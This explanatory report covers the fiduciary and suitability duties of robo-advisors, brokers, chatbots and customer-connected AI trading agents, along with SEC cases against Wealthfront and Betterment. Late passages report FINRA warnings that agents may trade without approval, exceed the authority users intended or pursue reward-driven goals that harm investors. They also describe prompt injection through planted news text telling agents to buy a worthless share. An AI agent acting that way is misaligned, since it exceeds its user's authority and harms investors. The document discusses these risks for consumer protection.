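The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and companies that are paid to advise others about securities. It does not define a fiduciary duty, but courts read one into it after a 1963 Supreme Court case. Ji's *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* describes the history of the case. An adviser had bought shares, recommended them to clients, and sold its own holding when the price rose. The Court held that the adviser had to disclose this practice, even if the adviser honestly believed its advice was sound.

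The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out advisers' current fiduciary duty and confirms in a footnote that it applies to robo-advisors. The duty of care mainly requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, seek good terms for her trades if it chooses the broker, and monitor her investments as often as the agreed relationship requires. The duty of loyalty requires it to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for her to give informed consent.

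To give suitable advice, an adviser must make reasonable inquiries into a retail client's finances, experience and goals. It can generally rely on the client's answers and isn't at fault if the client misled it. It doesn't have to recommend the cheapest investment, but it needs a reason to think a more expensive one is better for the client. Disclosure alone does not make bad advice acceptable. A robo-advisor that disclosed every risk and conflict to the 62-year-old would still need reasonable grounds to believe that 80% in shares was right for her.

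How much monitoring an adviser owes a client depends on their arrangement. A planner who charges once for a single financial plan probably has no duty to check on it later, while an adviser who collects a percentage of the account every year has a fairly extensive duty to monitor it. Suppose the client joined a robo-advisor at 45, when 80% in shares was reasonable. If the company never asked about her plans again and left her at 80%, it could have breached its duty without making a bad recommendation.

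A client and adviser can agree to narrow the service, for example to one savings goal, but the client can't waive the fiduciary duty itself. The SEC doesn't have to prove that an adviser intended harm, because negligence is enough under one part of the Act. This matters for software because a company can easily build a careless questionnaire without anyone meaning to mislead a client.

### SEC staff guidance for robo-advisors

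In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisors could meet these duties. The guidance covers disclosure, questionnaires and internal controls. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints it in full.

Many clients never speak to anyone at the company, so its website may be their only source of information. The staff suggested that companies explain what the algorithm does, its assumptions and limits, how much human oversight it has, and how they use each client's answers. This last explanation matters because Tertilt and Scholz later found that some robo-advisors asked questions that had no effect on the result. The staff also warned companies not to imply that they offer a full financial plan if they ignore a client's debts or taxes.

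Some of the questionnaires the staff reviewed asked only about age, income and financial goals. Some gave clients no way to add context, and the companies' staff could not always ask follow-up questions. The reviewing staff set no minimum number of questions, but suggested that companies make the questions clear and either warn clients about inconsistent answers or flag those answers for review. If the 62-year-old wrote that she needed the money in three years but also chose "maximum long-term growth", the software could stop and ask her which was right.

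Clients can also cause a mismatch by rejecting the recommended portfolio, for example by switching from 20% in shares to 80%. The staff suggested that the software explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why the recommended portfolio may suit the client better. They did not suggest blocking the client's choice. In the French trial described earlier, most clients who rejected their recommended profile chose a riskier one, so switches like this are probably common.

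The suggestions for internal controls include testing the code before and after release, telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and supervising any outside company that supplies the algorithm. Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) points out that none of these is mandatory. The law firm also worried that regulators might hold automated advice to a higher standard because software leaves a record that human judgement does not. Such a record would help a client show exactly what she told the company and what it did with her answers.

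### Brokers' recommendations and discretion

A broker's main business is carrying out customers' trades. The Advisers Act exempts brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to that business and who charge nothing extra for it. Since June 2020, they have had to follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) whenever they recommend a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer.

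Reg BI requires the broker to understand the investment and to have reasonable grounds for believing that it is in this customer's best interest. The broker must consider her investment profile, including her age, time horizon and need for cash. It must also disclose important facts, manage its conflicts and keep written procedures for following the rule. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation. Unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, it need not check later that the investment still suits her.

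Reg BI is partly stricter about conflicts than the adviser's duty, but it was written with human salespeople in mind. If a conflict gives an individual employee a reason to put the broker's interest first, such as a bonus for selling a certain fund, the broker must reduce the conflict's effect as well as disclose it. Software isn't paid a bonus, so this requirement may not apply if managers design a tool that favours the same fund, though the broker still can't put its own interest ahead of the customer's.

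The broker's tool must also make a recommendation before any of this applies. Regulators consider how closely a message is tailored to the customer and whether it amounts to a call to trade. A chart showing how people in their sixties might divide their savings could count as education. A tool that asks for a customer's age and then shows her four named funds beside a "buy" button is much more likely to be making a recommendation.

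The rules change if the broker can trade without asking. In a 2019 companion interpretation, which Morgan Lewis' *In Focus* mentions, the SEC explained when a broker's advice is incidental to its main business and therefore exempt from the Advisers Act. A broker with unlimited discretion over an account, such as one that manages a client's whole portfolio, falls outside the exemption and owes the client a fiduciary duty under the Act. A broker with limited discretion can still qualify. For example, it may choose the time and price of an order, trade occasionally for a customer who is away for up to a few months, or buy or sell within specific limits that the customer has set.

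### The end of the Labor Department's rule

Much of a 62-year-old's savings may be in a 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan. An adviser can profit by persuading her to move this money into an account it manages. Pension law imposes separate fiduciary duties, but only on certain advisers.

Under a 1975 test, someone who gives investment advice for a fee becomes a fiduciary only if the advice is regular, tailored to the investor, and understood by both sides to be a primary basis for the investor's decisions. A single recommendation to move a 401(k) usually fails this test because it isn't regular. In 2024 the Labor Department issued a rule that would have covered such one-off advice, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reports.

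The rule never took effect. Two Texas courts suspended it in July 2024 and struck it down on March 12 and 17, 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). On March 18 the Department restored the old test and said it had no current plans to write another rule. It also withdrew an earlier interpretation that allowed a first recommendation to count as regular advice if both sides expected the relationship to continue.

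The client still has some protection. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) notes that Reg BI and state best interest standards remain in force. Reg BI covers a broker's advice to move retirement money, and the SEC's 2019 interpretation covers the same advice from an adviser. The ruling most affects sellers of products outside securities law, such as some insurance contracts, and the stricter pension rules on conflicts.

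### The suitability test in the European Union

Under EU law, a company's duties depend on the service it provides. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services since 2018, applies the same suitability test to investment advice and portfolio management. The company must find out about the client's knowledge, experience, finances, ability to bear losses, aims and tolerance for risk. If it lacks the necessary information, it may not recommend an investment or make one for her. The company remains fully responsible for the assessment when it uses software to carry it out.

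Advice here means a personal recommendation about particular investments that the company presents as suitable for the client or bases on her circumstances. "People your age should hold fewer shares" is general information, but "this fund suits you" is advice.

For most other services, the company applies a lighter test called appropriateness, which checks only whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks. If she doesn't, the company must warn her, but she can still go ahead. For simple products such as ordinary shares and most funds, the company can skip this test when she places the order on her own initiative. The 62-year-old could therefore buy a fund that holds 80% shares through an online broker without anyone asking when she needs the money.

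EU law does separate advising from acting in its rules on payments from fund companies. Portfolio managers and advisers who call themselves independent may not keep these payments. Other advisers may, if they disclose the payments and use them to improve the service. A discretionary robo-advisor therefore faces a stricter rule on this conflict of interest than an advice-only service that doesn't claim to be independent.

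The European Commission proposed a reform of these rules in May 2023, including a partial ban on such payments. In December 2025, the European Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal that dropped the ban but tightened the conditions for accepting payments and required companies to show that products offer value for money. Countries will have about two years to change their laws once the reform is final, so the existing tests still apply.

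### Advice, guidance and targeted support in Britain

The UK kept most of the MiFID II rules after leaving the EU. A company authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, gives regulated advice when it recommends a particular investment to a particular person, and it must then assess suitability. Guidance provides information or general options without such a recommendation. Guidance is much cheaper to offer, but a company that offers only guidance can't tell a client which option to choose, even when one is obviously bad for her.

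Targeted support, which began in April 2026, lies between the two. An authorised company defines a group of people with similar needs and prepares a suggestion for everyone in it. It must reasonably expect the suggestion to leave them better off, but it doesn't have to assess each person's full circumstances. For example, a company could suggest a low-risk fund to customers who will need their savings within five years.

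This could help the 62-year-old if the company puts her in that group. If it groups customers only by age and account size, she might get the same suggestion as someone who won't touch the money until 80. The quality of targeted support therefore depends heavily on how companies group their customers. Choosing the groups is much like choosing risk profiles, but with less information about each client.

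General chatbots make the boundary harder to draw because one conversation can move from information to a recommendation. Davies (2026), in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, notes that the FCA regulates activities, not technologies. A chatbot that explains how a tax-free savings account works is only giving information. If it then analyses someone's finances, goals and attitude to risk and picks a fund for them, the company behind it may be giving advice without authorisation. The British definition of advice is wider for companies without FCA authorisation, and can cover advice about a particular investment even if it isn't tailored to anyone.

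In an October 2026 speech, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said this boundary was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help with investing. Of those who used it for advice, only 40% knew they would have no recourse if something went wrong. Rusu said the FCA did not simply want to extend its powers and would try to make the existing boundary clear. A clearer boundary would help people choose between services, but it would not provide compensation for the 60% who did not know they lacked recourse.

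### One client, three services

Suppose the 62-year-old tells a broker's tool, a discretionary robo-advisor and a general chatbot, when each asks about her plans, that she needs the money in three years. The broker's tool and the chatbot recommend the same named funds, with 80% in shares, and the robo-advisor buys them for her. The chatbot belongs to a technology company that isn't registered to give investment advice.

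| Service | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's tool | Best interest standard when it makes the recommendation | Suitability | Suitability |
| Discretionary robo-advisor | Fiduciary duty, including monitoring | Suitability, and no payments from fund companies | Suitability, with similar limits on payments |
| General chatbot | Unsettled | Probably advice that needs authorisation, if offered as a business | Probably advice that needs authorisation, if offered as a business |

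The broker and the robo-advisor would both struggle to defend the recommendation. Her answers gave a three-year horizon, and no ordinary reading of them supports 80% in shares. Their defence would be stronger if she had large savings elsewhere and said she could delay paying off the mortgage. It would also be stronger if she had entered a 20-year horizon by mistake, unless her other answers should have triggered a check.

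Suppose shares fall by 35% and the rest of the portfolio keeps its value. The client has $72,000 left. She would have had $93,000 with 20% in shares, so a reasonable estimate of her loss from the bad advice is $21,000.

In the United States, she can't sue the broker directly for breaking Reg BI, because the SEC did not give customers that right. She can claim that the broker was negligent or broke its contract, usually before FINRA arbitrators, who may take the rule into account. Her position against the robo-advisor is similar. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act's fiduciary provisions. They can ask a court to cancel the contract and return the fees, but at 0.25% a year she would get back only about $250 a year. To recover the $21,000, she would have to bring a state-law claim for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty. A contract clause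 that appears to rule out such claims may be unlawful, because the SEC considers these clauses likely to mislead retail clients about their rights.

In Britain, a client can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a regulated company to compensate her. She can also sue for a loss caused by a breach of the FCA's suitability rules. In the EU, a client's right to damages depends mostly on national law.

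The chatbot is the hardest case. In the United States, its developer might count as an investment adviser if it gives personal advice about securities as a business and is paid for it. A monthly subscription could count as pay, but it is unclear whether advising on securities is part of the business of a company whose chatbot answers questions about everything. In early 2026, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division responsible for advisers, acknowledged that the agency had yet to settle when AI tools give investment advice or require registration (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026). If the developer is not an adviser, the client would have to rely on general law, such as claims for negligence or misleading marketing. The developer would probably reply that it told her in its terms not to treat the answers as financial advice.

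Private claims also miss many bad recommendations. Under the assumptions above, the 80% portfolio would leave the client with more money than the 20% one about two times in three. She would then have no loss to claim for, although the recommendation was just as unsuitable. A regulator can act for thousands of clients at once, without waiting for the market to fall. But the SEC's main cases against robo-advisors over their cash holdings have concerned what the companies told clients.

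### Can software be a fiduciary?

Legally, the company is the fiduciary and the software is its method of giving advice. People disagree about whether a company can meet its duty if no person considers the client's situation. The SEC describes a fiduciary as someone who adopts the client's goals as their own, and critics doubt that a form can establish what those goals are.

Massachusetts' securities regulator said in April 2016 that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. InvestmentNews' *Fiduciary double standard gives robos a free ride* asks whether any questionnaire has ever been enough for an adviser to determine a client's finances and objectives. A human adviser might notice that the 62-year-old hesitated over a question, or learn in passing that her husband was ill.

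Ji replied in 2017 that such criticism holds software to a higher standard than the law sets for human advisers. No federal rule requires human advisers to have professional credentials. The SEC seldom brings cases over unsuitable advice, and those it does bring usually involve extreme conduct, such as an adviser borrowing money to buy speculative shares for cautious clients. By that standard, an ordinary robo-advisor's portfolio of broad funds is very unlikely to breach the duty of care.

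This is a good answer to the charge that robo-advisors can't meet the standard in practice. It is weaker as an account of what the duty requires, since regulators may overlook poor advice for lack of staff or evidence. A low standard for human advisers could equally be a reason to raise it for everyone. Still, the Canadian evidence described earlier supports Ji's comparison with human advisers in one respect. It suggests that advisers' own preferences can shape a portfolio more than the client's needs do, so having a person consider the client's situation does not guarantee that the portfolio reflects it.

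The SEC settled part of the dispute in 2019 when it confirmed that robo-advisors owe the same fiduciary duty as other advisers, rejecting the idea that automation alone disqualifies them. It did not say how much a questionnaire must cover, so a court could still find a particular one inadequate.

Ji thought regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a company can build its own conflicts of interest into an algorithm even though nobody can bribe the algorithm itself. Duffy and Parrish's argument about conflicts in robo-advisors, described earlier, supports this view, and later enforcement has mostly confirmed it. Ji's remedy, a stricter disclosure rule for conflicts, looks less convincing now that experiments have shown that warnings can do little to counter a persuasive chatbot's influence.

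A chatbot built on a language model can ask the follow-up questions that critics found missing in 2017, and it could easily ask the 62-year-old what happens if she has only $72,000 when the mortgage is due. But it can also misunderstand her answer, and its developer can't check every possible conversation in advance. A company could have a chatbot interview the client and use fixed rules to limit the resulting portfolio, such as a maximum of 30% in shares for money needed within three years. This combination would probably satisfy the duty of care better than either alone.

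### Acting, advising and the provider's status

When a US broker starts trading for a client, its duties change a great deal, because with broad discretion it must follow the Advisers Act and usually has to monitor the account. A registered adviser's duties change much less. The SEC cites the legal scholar Arthur Laby, who notes that an adviser who has agreed to supervise an account continuously must do so even if the client approves every trade. In the EU and the UK, suitability rules apply whether the provider advises or trades, and the main change is a stricter rule on outside payments.

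Discretion also brings special rules. Someone who controls the investments in an American workplace pension is a fiduciary even if they don't meet the 1975 test for advice. A robo-advisor that manages thousands of identical portfolios could look like an unregistered investment fund. Dechert explains that it can avoid that status by managing each account according to the client's circumstances and letting the client impose reasonable restrictions. This may be one reason robo-advisors let clients exclude particular shares.

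The law has no separate category for execution by default. A service that trades unless the client objects is probably exercising discretion, since silence is not an instruction. This seems right, because in the British experiment the default determined what happened to most people's money. A broker therefore could not safely rely on a 24-hour cancellation window to avoid the fiduciary duty.

Depending on the provider, a client in the United States could receive the same recommendation under a continuing fiduciary duty, under a duty that applies only at the time a broker makes the recommendation, or under no clear investment duty at all. This difference is larger than the one between advising and acting, and it is the one the client is least likely to notice. In the EU and the UK, a personal recommendation counts as advice whoever gives it, but if the company is unauthorised, that rule does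 the client little good until a regulator enforces it.

Regulators have begun to comment on software that acts. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Daly said in January 2026 that AI models that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement. He was talking about how advisers vote clients' shares at company meetings, so the remark is only a hint about trading. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of tools they deploy.

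That principle covers the broker's tool and the robo-advisor well. It is harder to apply when a customer connects another company's AI agent to her brokerage account. In June 2026, seven members of Congress wrote to the SEC about brokers that offer such connections but say they do not recommend, supervise or audit the agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The members asked whether Reg BI still binds the broker and when an agent's developer must register. If the broker has recommended nothing and the developer is not an adviser, the 62-year-old could give software full control of her $100,000 and have less legal protection than if a broker had suggested a fund.

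## Who answers for errors by robo-advisors and by AI trading agents

A legal duty helps a client only if someone notices that a company has broken it. Breaches are hardest to notice when software fails to do something, because an account in which nothing happened looks normal. Two of the best-documented errors by US robo-advisors were of this kind, and both involved tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to cut a client's tax.

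### Tax-loss harvesting at Wealthfront and Betterment

From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales, the quick repurchases that cancel the tax deduction for a loss, but nobody had programmed the software to do this. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade. They occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting.

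Most of these clients probably lost little. Wash sales accounted for about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. For a client with $5,000 of harvested losses and a 25% tax rate, 2.3% is $115 of losses, or about $29 of tax. A wash sale also usually delays the deduction rather than eliminating it.

Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $250,000 penalty to the US Treasury. The SEC required it to send every client a copy of the order but not to compensate them. The penalty also covered marketing violations, such as paying bloggers for referring new clients without the required disclosures. The case was among the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisors. The SEC did not explain how it had discovered the false statement.

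It described Betterment's failures in much more detail. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) covers three problems, which together cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The last column divides each loss by the number of clients or accounts that suffered it:

| Problem | Period | Clients or accounts that lost | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software checked accounts every other day, not daily | January 2016 – April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
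| Software harvested less for clients who mixed portfolios | September 2017 – January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | $310 |
| Two coding errors switched harvesting off | November 2015 – January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

Only the coding errors stopped the software from working as Betterment had designed it. Betterment chose to check accounts less often because of limits on how much it could trade, but it kept advertising daily checks. In mixed portfolios, the software left some losses unharvested for a sensible reason: if one of a client's portfolios sold a fund and another bought the same fund, she could end up with a wash sale. But Betterment was at fault for not telling her about this restriction, since she might have preferred to keep a single portfolio.

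In one of the coding errors, two databases failed to exchange information properly, and the software never scanned at least 150 accounts whose owners had switched harvesting on. The other error had the same effect on more than 600 accounts held by joint trusts. Each error lasted more than two and a half years. Betterment found the trust error because a client asked about it, and the database error because an outside adviser who used its platform asked about it.

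Most of the other affected clients gained nothing from these questions. Betterment fixed the trust accounts in 2018 but told no other client, because it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything. In 2019 it told clients affected by the database error that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018, although it knew the error had lasted nearly three years. It credited some of them with about $28,600 in total. It also credited about $9,000 to the outside adviser's clients, who had lost out because of the rule on mixed portfolios, but paid nothing to other clients with the same problem.

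In July 2018, Betterment added a clause to its contract saying that it was not liable if it failed to harvest a loss. It didn't notify existing clients. Under the contract, they were supposed to check the website from time to time for changes.

Betterment settled in April 2023, also without admitting or denying the findings, and paid $9 million into a fund for the affected clients. This is more than twice their estimated loss, so it should repay them in full with interest. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested. A few hundred people could still have lost a serious amount, and the SEC's order came more than seven years after the first coding error began.

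### What the SEC's examiners found in 2021

Other robo-advisors probably checked about as little as Betterment did. In November 2021, SEC staff published findings from examinations of companies that offered automated advice. Nearly all of the companies had received a deficiency letter, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Such a letter lists weaknesses for the company to correct, but it carries no fine and doesn't establish that any client lost money.

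The examiners found that many companies did not test whether their advice matched clients' objectives. Some had no specific procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as promised. Some that rented their software from another provider had no procedures for assessing that provider's practices. Some did not tell clients what happened to the profits and losses from trading errors. More than half used contract clauses that limited their liability in ways that could conflict with their fiduciary duty.

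The examiners also described better practices. Some companies tested their algorithms at least quarterly. Most limited who could change the code and told compliance staff, who check that the company follows the law, before making important changes.

Quarterly tests could have prevented most of the harm from Betterment's coding errors. The error in the trust accounts lasted about 31 months. If a test had caught it after three months, and losses had built up evenly, clients would have avoided about nine-tenths of the loss. The test is a simple comparison between the list of clients who switched harvesting on and the list of accounts that the software scanned. But Betterment did not keep accurate records of who had switched harvesting on until October 2017, so the test would have been unreliable before then.

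Dechert objected that some of the SEC's expectations required more coordination between compliance, investment and software staff than was yet practical. That may have been true of many firms, but the Betterment case supports the SEC's position. Until April 2021, Betterment had no adequate procedure to ensure that its engineers told the people reviewing its disclosures about software changes. The false claim about daily checks went uncorrected for more than three years, including almost two years after the company adopted a policy meant to catch such mistakes.

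### From an instruction to a trade

An AI trading agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can place trades in a customer's account within limits the customer sets. Robinhood, a US online broker, began letting customers connect one on May 27, 2026, according to Finder. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June with Coinbase for Agents, and the German broker Scalable Capital also lets customers connect AI assistants.

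Robinhood's customers can choose Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or any other agent to trade for them, as long as it supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The customer opens and funds a separate account for the agent, which can trade only in that account. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past transactions.

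Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into the account and gives the agent one of Robinhood's sample instructions, to buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to the agent in June 2026. The agent would use them to check the account's buying power, look up the stock's current price and previous close, and confirm that it could buy a fractional share. It could then ask Robinhood to simulate the order and return any warnings.

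If the customer has set the agent to ask before trading, it shows her the order and waits for her approval. If she has set it to act without asking, it sends the order to Robinhood, which executes it and lists it in her account history. The agent can cancel an order only while it is still open.

The customer probably wants to buy once on each bad day, but her instruction doesn't say so. An early version of Robinhood's agent could run scheduled tasks as often as every minute. If an agent checked the price that often and treated each check as a new fall while the price stayed 2% down, it would make 50 purchases and use up the $5,000 in 50 minutes. A capable model would probably buy once or ask what she meant. If it didn't, all 50 orders could be valid, and Robinhood would have no way of knowing that she had wanted only one.

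The account balance is the main spending limit. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents with two controls, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase (Robinhood, *Agentic Credit Card*). A monthly limit on trading would help the customer in this example more than the balance does, because it could stop the agent before the money ran out.

The balance also limits losses less reliably than it did at launch. In June an agent could only buy shares and sell those the customer owned, so she could lose no more than she had put in. Robinhood has since added cryptocurrency and options (contracts to buy or sell an investment at a set price). With some complicated options strategies, the customer can lose more than she invested.

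Limiting an agent's tools can still rule out some mistakes. An AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet reportedly sent a stranger tokens worth about $250,000 by mistake. Robinhood's list of tools in June included none for moving money out of the account, so a connected agent could have lost the customer's $5,000 through bad trades but could not have sent it to someone else.

### Approvals and responsibility

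When it launched the service, Robinhood (2026) said that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". Robinhood later said on a product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that trade approvals are on by default, although Finder described them as still rolling out.

An agent that needs the customer's approval to trade works like an advice-only service, since nothing happens if she ignores it. If approvals are off, it works like a discretionary robo-advisor, except that nobody has agreed to monitor the account for her. The default setting probably matters a lot, as it did in the British experiment. But people who connect an agent may be unusually keen to avoid approving trades, and a customer who gets dozens of requests in a day has good reason to stop reading them or to switch approvals off.

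Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for what her AI agent does. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), Robinhood treats the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and requires her to watch the account and make sure the agent works as intended. Betterment took more than two and a half years to notice that a feature had never switched on, even though it had its own engineers and access to every account. A customer can see only her own account and knows much less about how the software works.

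Robinhood has since added its own agent to its app. The company's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees who tested the agent before release, and the terms for the public may differ. Robinhood chose the language model, which Anthropic supplied, and built the tools, the interface and the connection to the user's account. Yet the agreement states that the agent gives no investment advice, that its answers are not Robinhood's, and that the user is responsible for the strategy and every trade.

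Testers also accepted that they might not see prices or legally required disclosures if the agent traded while they were away, and that this would give them no claim against Robinhood. Pausing the agent would stop new orders but would not cancel any that Robinhood had already received. Complaints typed into the chat would not count as formal complaints, because nobody monitored the chat for them.

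*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), points out that the SEC chairman's principle that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy should be easiest to apply when the broker builds the agent itself. The employee agreement suggests that even this case could end in a dispute. Robinhood could argue that it deployed a tool to carry out the customer's instructions, and that the tool did so. A customer could reply that a system that reads the news and picks her shares is doing an adviser's work, whatever the contract calls it.

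### FINRA's warnings and the letter from Congress

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had described many of the risks before Robinhood's launch. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user intended. Agents may also misuse sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge. Many steps of reasoning can make an agent's decision difficult to trace, and a badly designed reward may teach an agent to pursue goals that harm investors. Agents also have the usual faults of language models, such as inventing facts.

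The report suggests that brokers consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to require a person's approval, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions. In January 2026, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described six kinds of agent that brokers were exploring, including one for trading. He added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. His article created no new rules, but FINRA's existing rules apply to any technology a broker uses.

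This advice fits an agent that the broker builds or buys. When a customer brings her own agent, the broker can't test the model or read its instructions, but it can still control what the agent can do. In the example of the falling share, Robinhood could not have known that the agent had misunderstood the customer, but it could have let her set a daily limit of $500.

In June 2026, Foster and Sherman, both members of Congress, sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions, some of them about limits of this kind. They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended caps on funding, positions and order sizes, along with approval procedures, transaction records and a process for customer disputes. They also asked whether existing law gives the SEC enough power to act.

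Two of the lawmakers' other concerns have no close parallel in the cases against robo-advisors. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Robinhood suggests that customers have their agents study news and social media, so a fraudster could plant text there that tells agents to buy a worthless share. This can't happen to a conventional robo-advisor because it doesn't read the news. The other concern is that many agents built on the same few models could respond to an event in the same way and make price swings worse. The lawmakers offer no evidence that this has happened, and customers' varied instructions would reduce the risk, but agents using a popular model could still make the same trade in many small accounts.

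The letter's signatories asked the SEC for answers by July 31. elmerdata.ai found no public reply by August 13, but noted that agencies often answer such letters late or in private. All the signatories belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel the SEC to respond.

### Who could find and correct an error

The table compares the three arrangements. Its last column follows Robinhood's terms for agents that customers connect themselves.

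| | Advice-only service | Discretionary robo-advisor | Customer-connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective | Provider designs the method, and the client states her goals | Provider designs the method, and the client states her goals and accepts a risk profile | Customer, in her own words, which a model from another company interprets |
| Who can stop a trade | Client, by doing nothing | Provider's staff; the client can change her plan or leave, but rarely sees a trade in advance | Customer, if approvals are on; otherwise only by cancelling an open order or disconnecting the agent in time |
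| Who keeps the records | Provider keeps the advice, and the broker keeps the orders | Provider | Broker keeps the orders, and the AI company may keep the conversation |
| Who compensates the client | Provider, if it broke its duty | Provider, if it broke its duty | Nobody, under the broker's terms; a claim against the broker or the AI company would be uncertain |

The customer of a connected agent has the most freedom to choose the objective. She can ask for a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry, another of Robinhood's sample instructions, which no robo-advisor would let her build. If she chooses badly, it seems fair that she bear the loss. Making her bear it is much harder to defend when she gave a sensible instruction and the agent did something else.

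To prove that this happened, she would need both sets of records. Robinhood could show that it received 50 orders, but only the conversation could show that she had wanted one. Only the agent's intermediate steps, if anyone kept them, could show why it sent the rest. A robo-advisor's client has a simpler task because one company holds all the records, although some may be missing, as Betterment's were.

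Because a robo-advisor's clients share the same software, one client's question can also help protect the others. A question about one trust account led Betterment to an error in more than 600 such accounts. Betterment handled the discovery badly, but the SEC could later identify everyone affected and make the company pay. Customers who connect their own agents to a broker give different instructions to different models, so one person's complaint may reveal nothing about anyone else's account. The developer of a popular model might notice a common fault, but Robinhood's documents describe no arrangement for the developer to tell the broker or compensate the broker's customers.

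Customers of connected agents won't necessarily lose more money on average. Nobody has published a comparison, and a careful customer with a good model might do very well.

### Who sets the limits on agents

Robinhood lets an agent read all of a user's accounts but trade in only one. Gamba and colleagues argue that choices like this look technical but determine whose interests an agent can serve. They compare the history of robo-advisors with that of ad blockers, spam filters and the systems that recommend posts and videos. In each case, companies or industry bodies turned a question that people could argue about into a setting that users had to accept, which the researchers call depoliticisation.

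Ad blockers are their clearest example. In 2019 Google announced a new version of the interface that connects extensions to its Chrome browser. The new version limited how many filtering rules an extension could use and how it could apply them, though it did not ban ad blockers. Volunteers still maintained the public lists of advertisements to block, but Chrome could no longer run those lists in full. Firefox kept the older interface, and the same ad blocker still worked fully there.

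Spam filters show that a product can improve while its users lose influence. Volunteers once ran public lists of suspected spammers, and people could challenge a listing. Large email companies replaced these lists with filters trained on their own data. Much less spam reached inboxes, but outsiders could no longer see or contest the criteria.

Gamba and colleagues think people can organise to challenge such choices only under three conditions. People must be able to observe what the system does without the company's help. They need some infrastructure the company doesn't control, as Firefox was for ad blockers. And the institution that makes the rules must have a formal way for others to challenge those rules.

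They see the same pattern forming around MCP. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and a year later handed it to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and the foundation publishes notes of its technical meetings. But a board of companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI decides on budget, strategy and membership. Organisations that represent users have no formal role and no way to appeal a decision.

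From this, Gamba and colleagues conclude that training an agent to follow its user's wishes cannot be enough. Even a perfectly loyal agent can use only the services that its provider, the protocol and the other company allow. They propose that outside parties should be able to audit what agents do, that user groups should have a formal role in the foundation, and that agents' users should be owed a duty comparable to an adviser's fiduciary duty.

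Robinhood's service supports the general argument but suggests that it focuses too much on the protocol. MCP governs how an agent requests a service, but the broker decides which services to offer. Robinhood allowed only share trading in June and later added options and cryptocurrency. It also chose the separate account, the access to data and the default setting for approvals. A user group with a seat on the foundation's board would have had little say in any of these decisions.

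The protocol has also given customers some independence, because they can connect agents from competing companies or run their own, whereas a robo-advisor's client has to accept the provider's algorithm. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can run their own software today, but they worry that most people will use agents hosted by large providers, which decide what those agents may connect to. This is a reasonable concern about the future, but it is weak evidence that customers have already lost the choice.

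The robo-advisor cases are a harder test of the three conditions set by Gamba and colleagues. Clients could not inspect Betterment's code and had no independent system on which to run it. They still received compensation because the company owed them a duty and the SEC could demand its records. A regulator that can enforce such a duty and demand records can apparently make up for the lack of public access when the aim is to correct a particular error. Gamba and colleagues could reply that compensation after seven years does not give clients a say in how the service works. The SEC's abandoned rule on conflicts of interest supports them, as does the Ally settlement, which let the company leave its cash holding unchanged.

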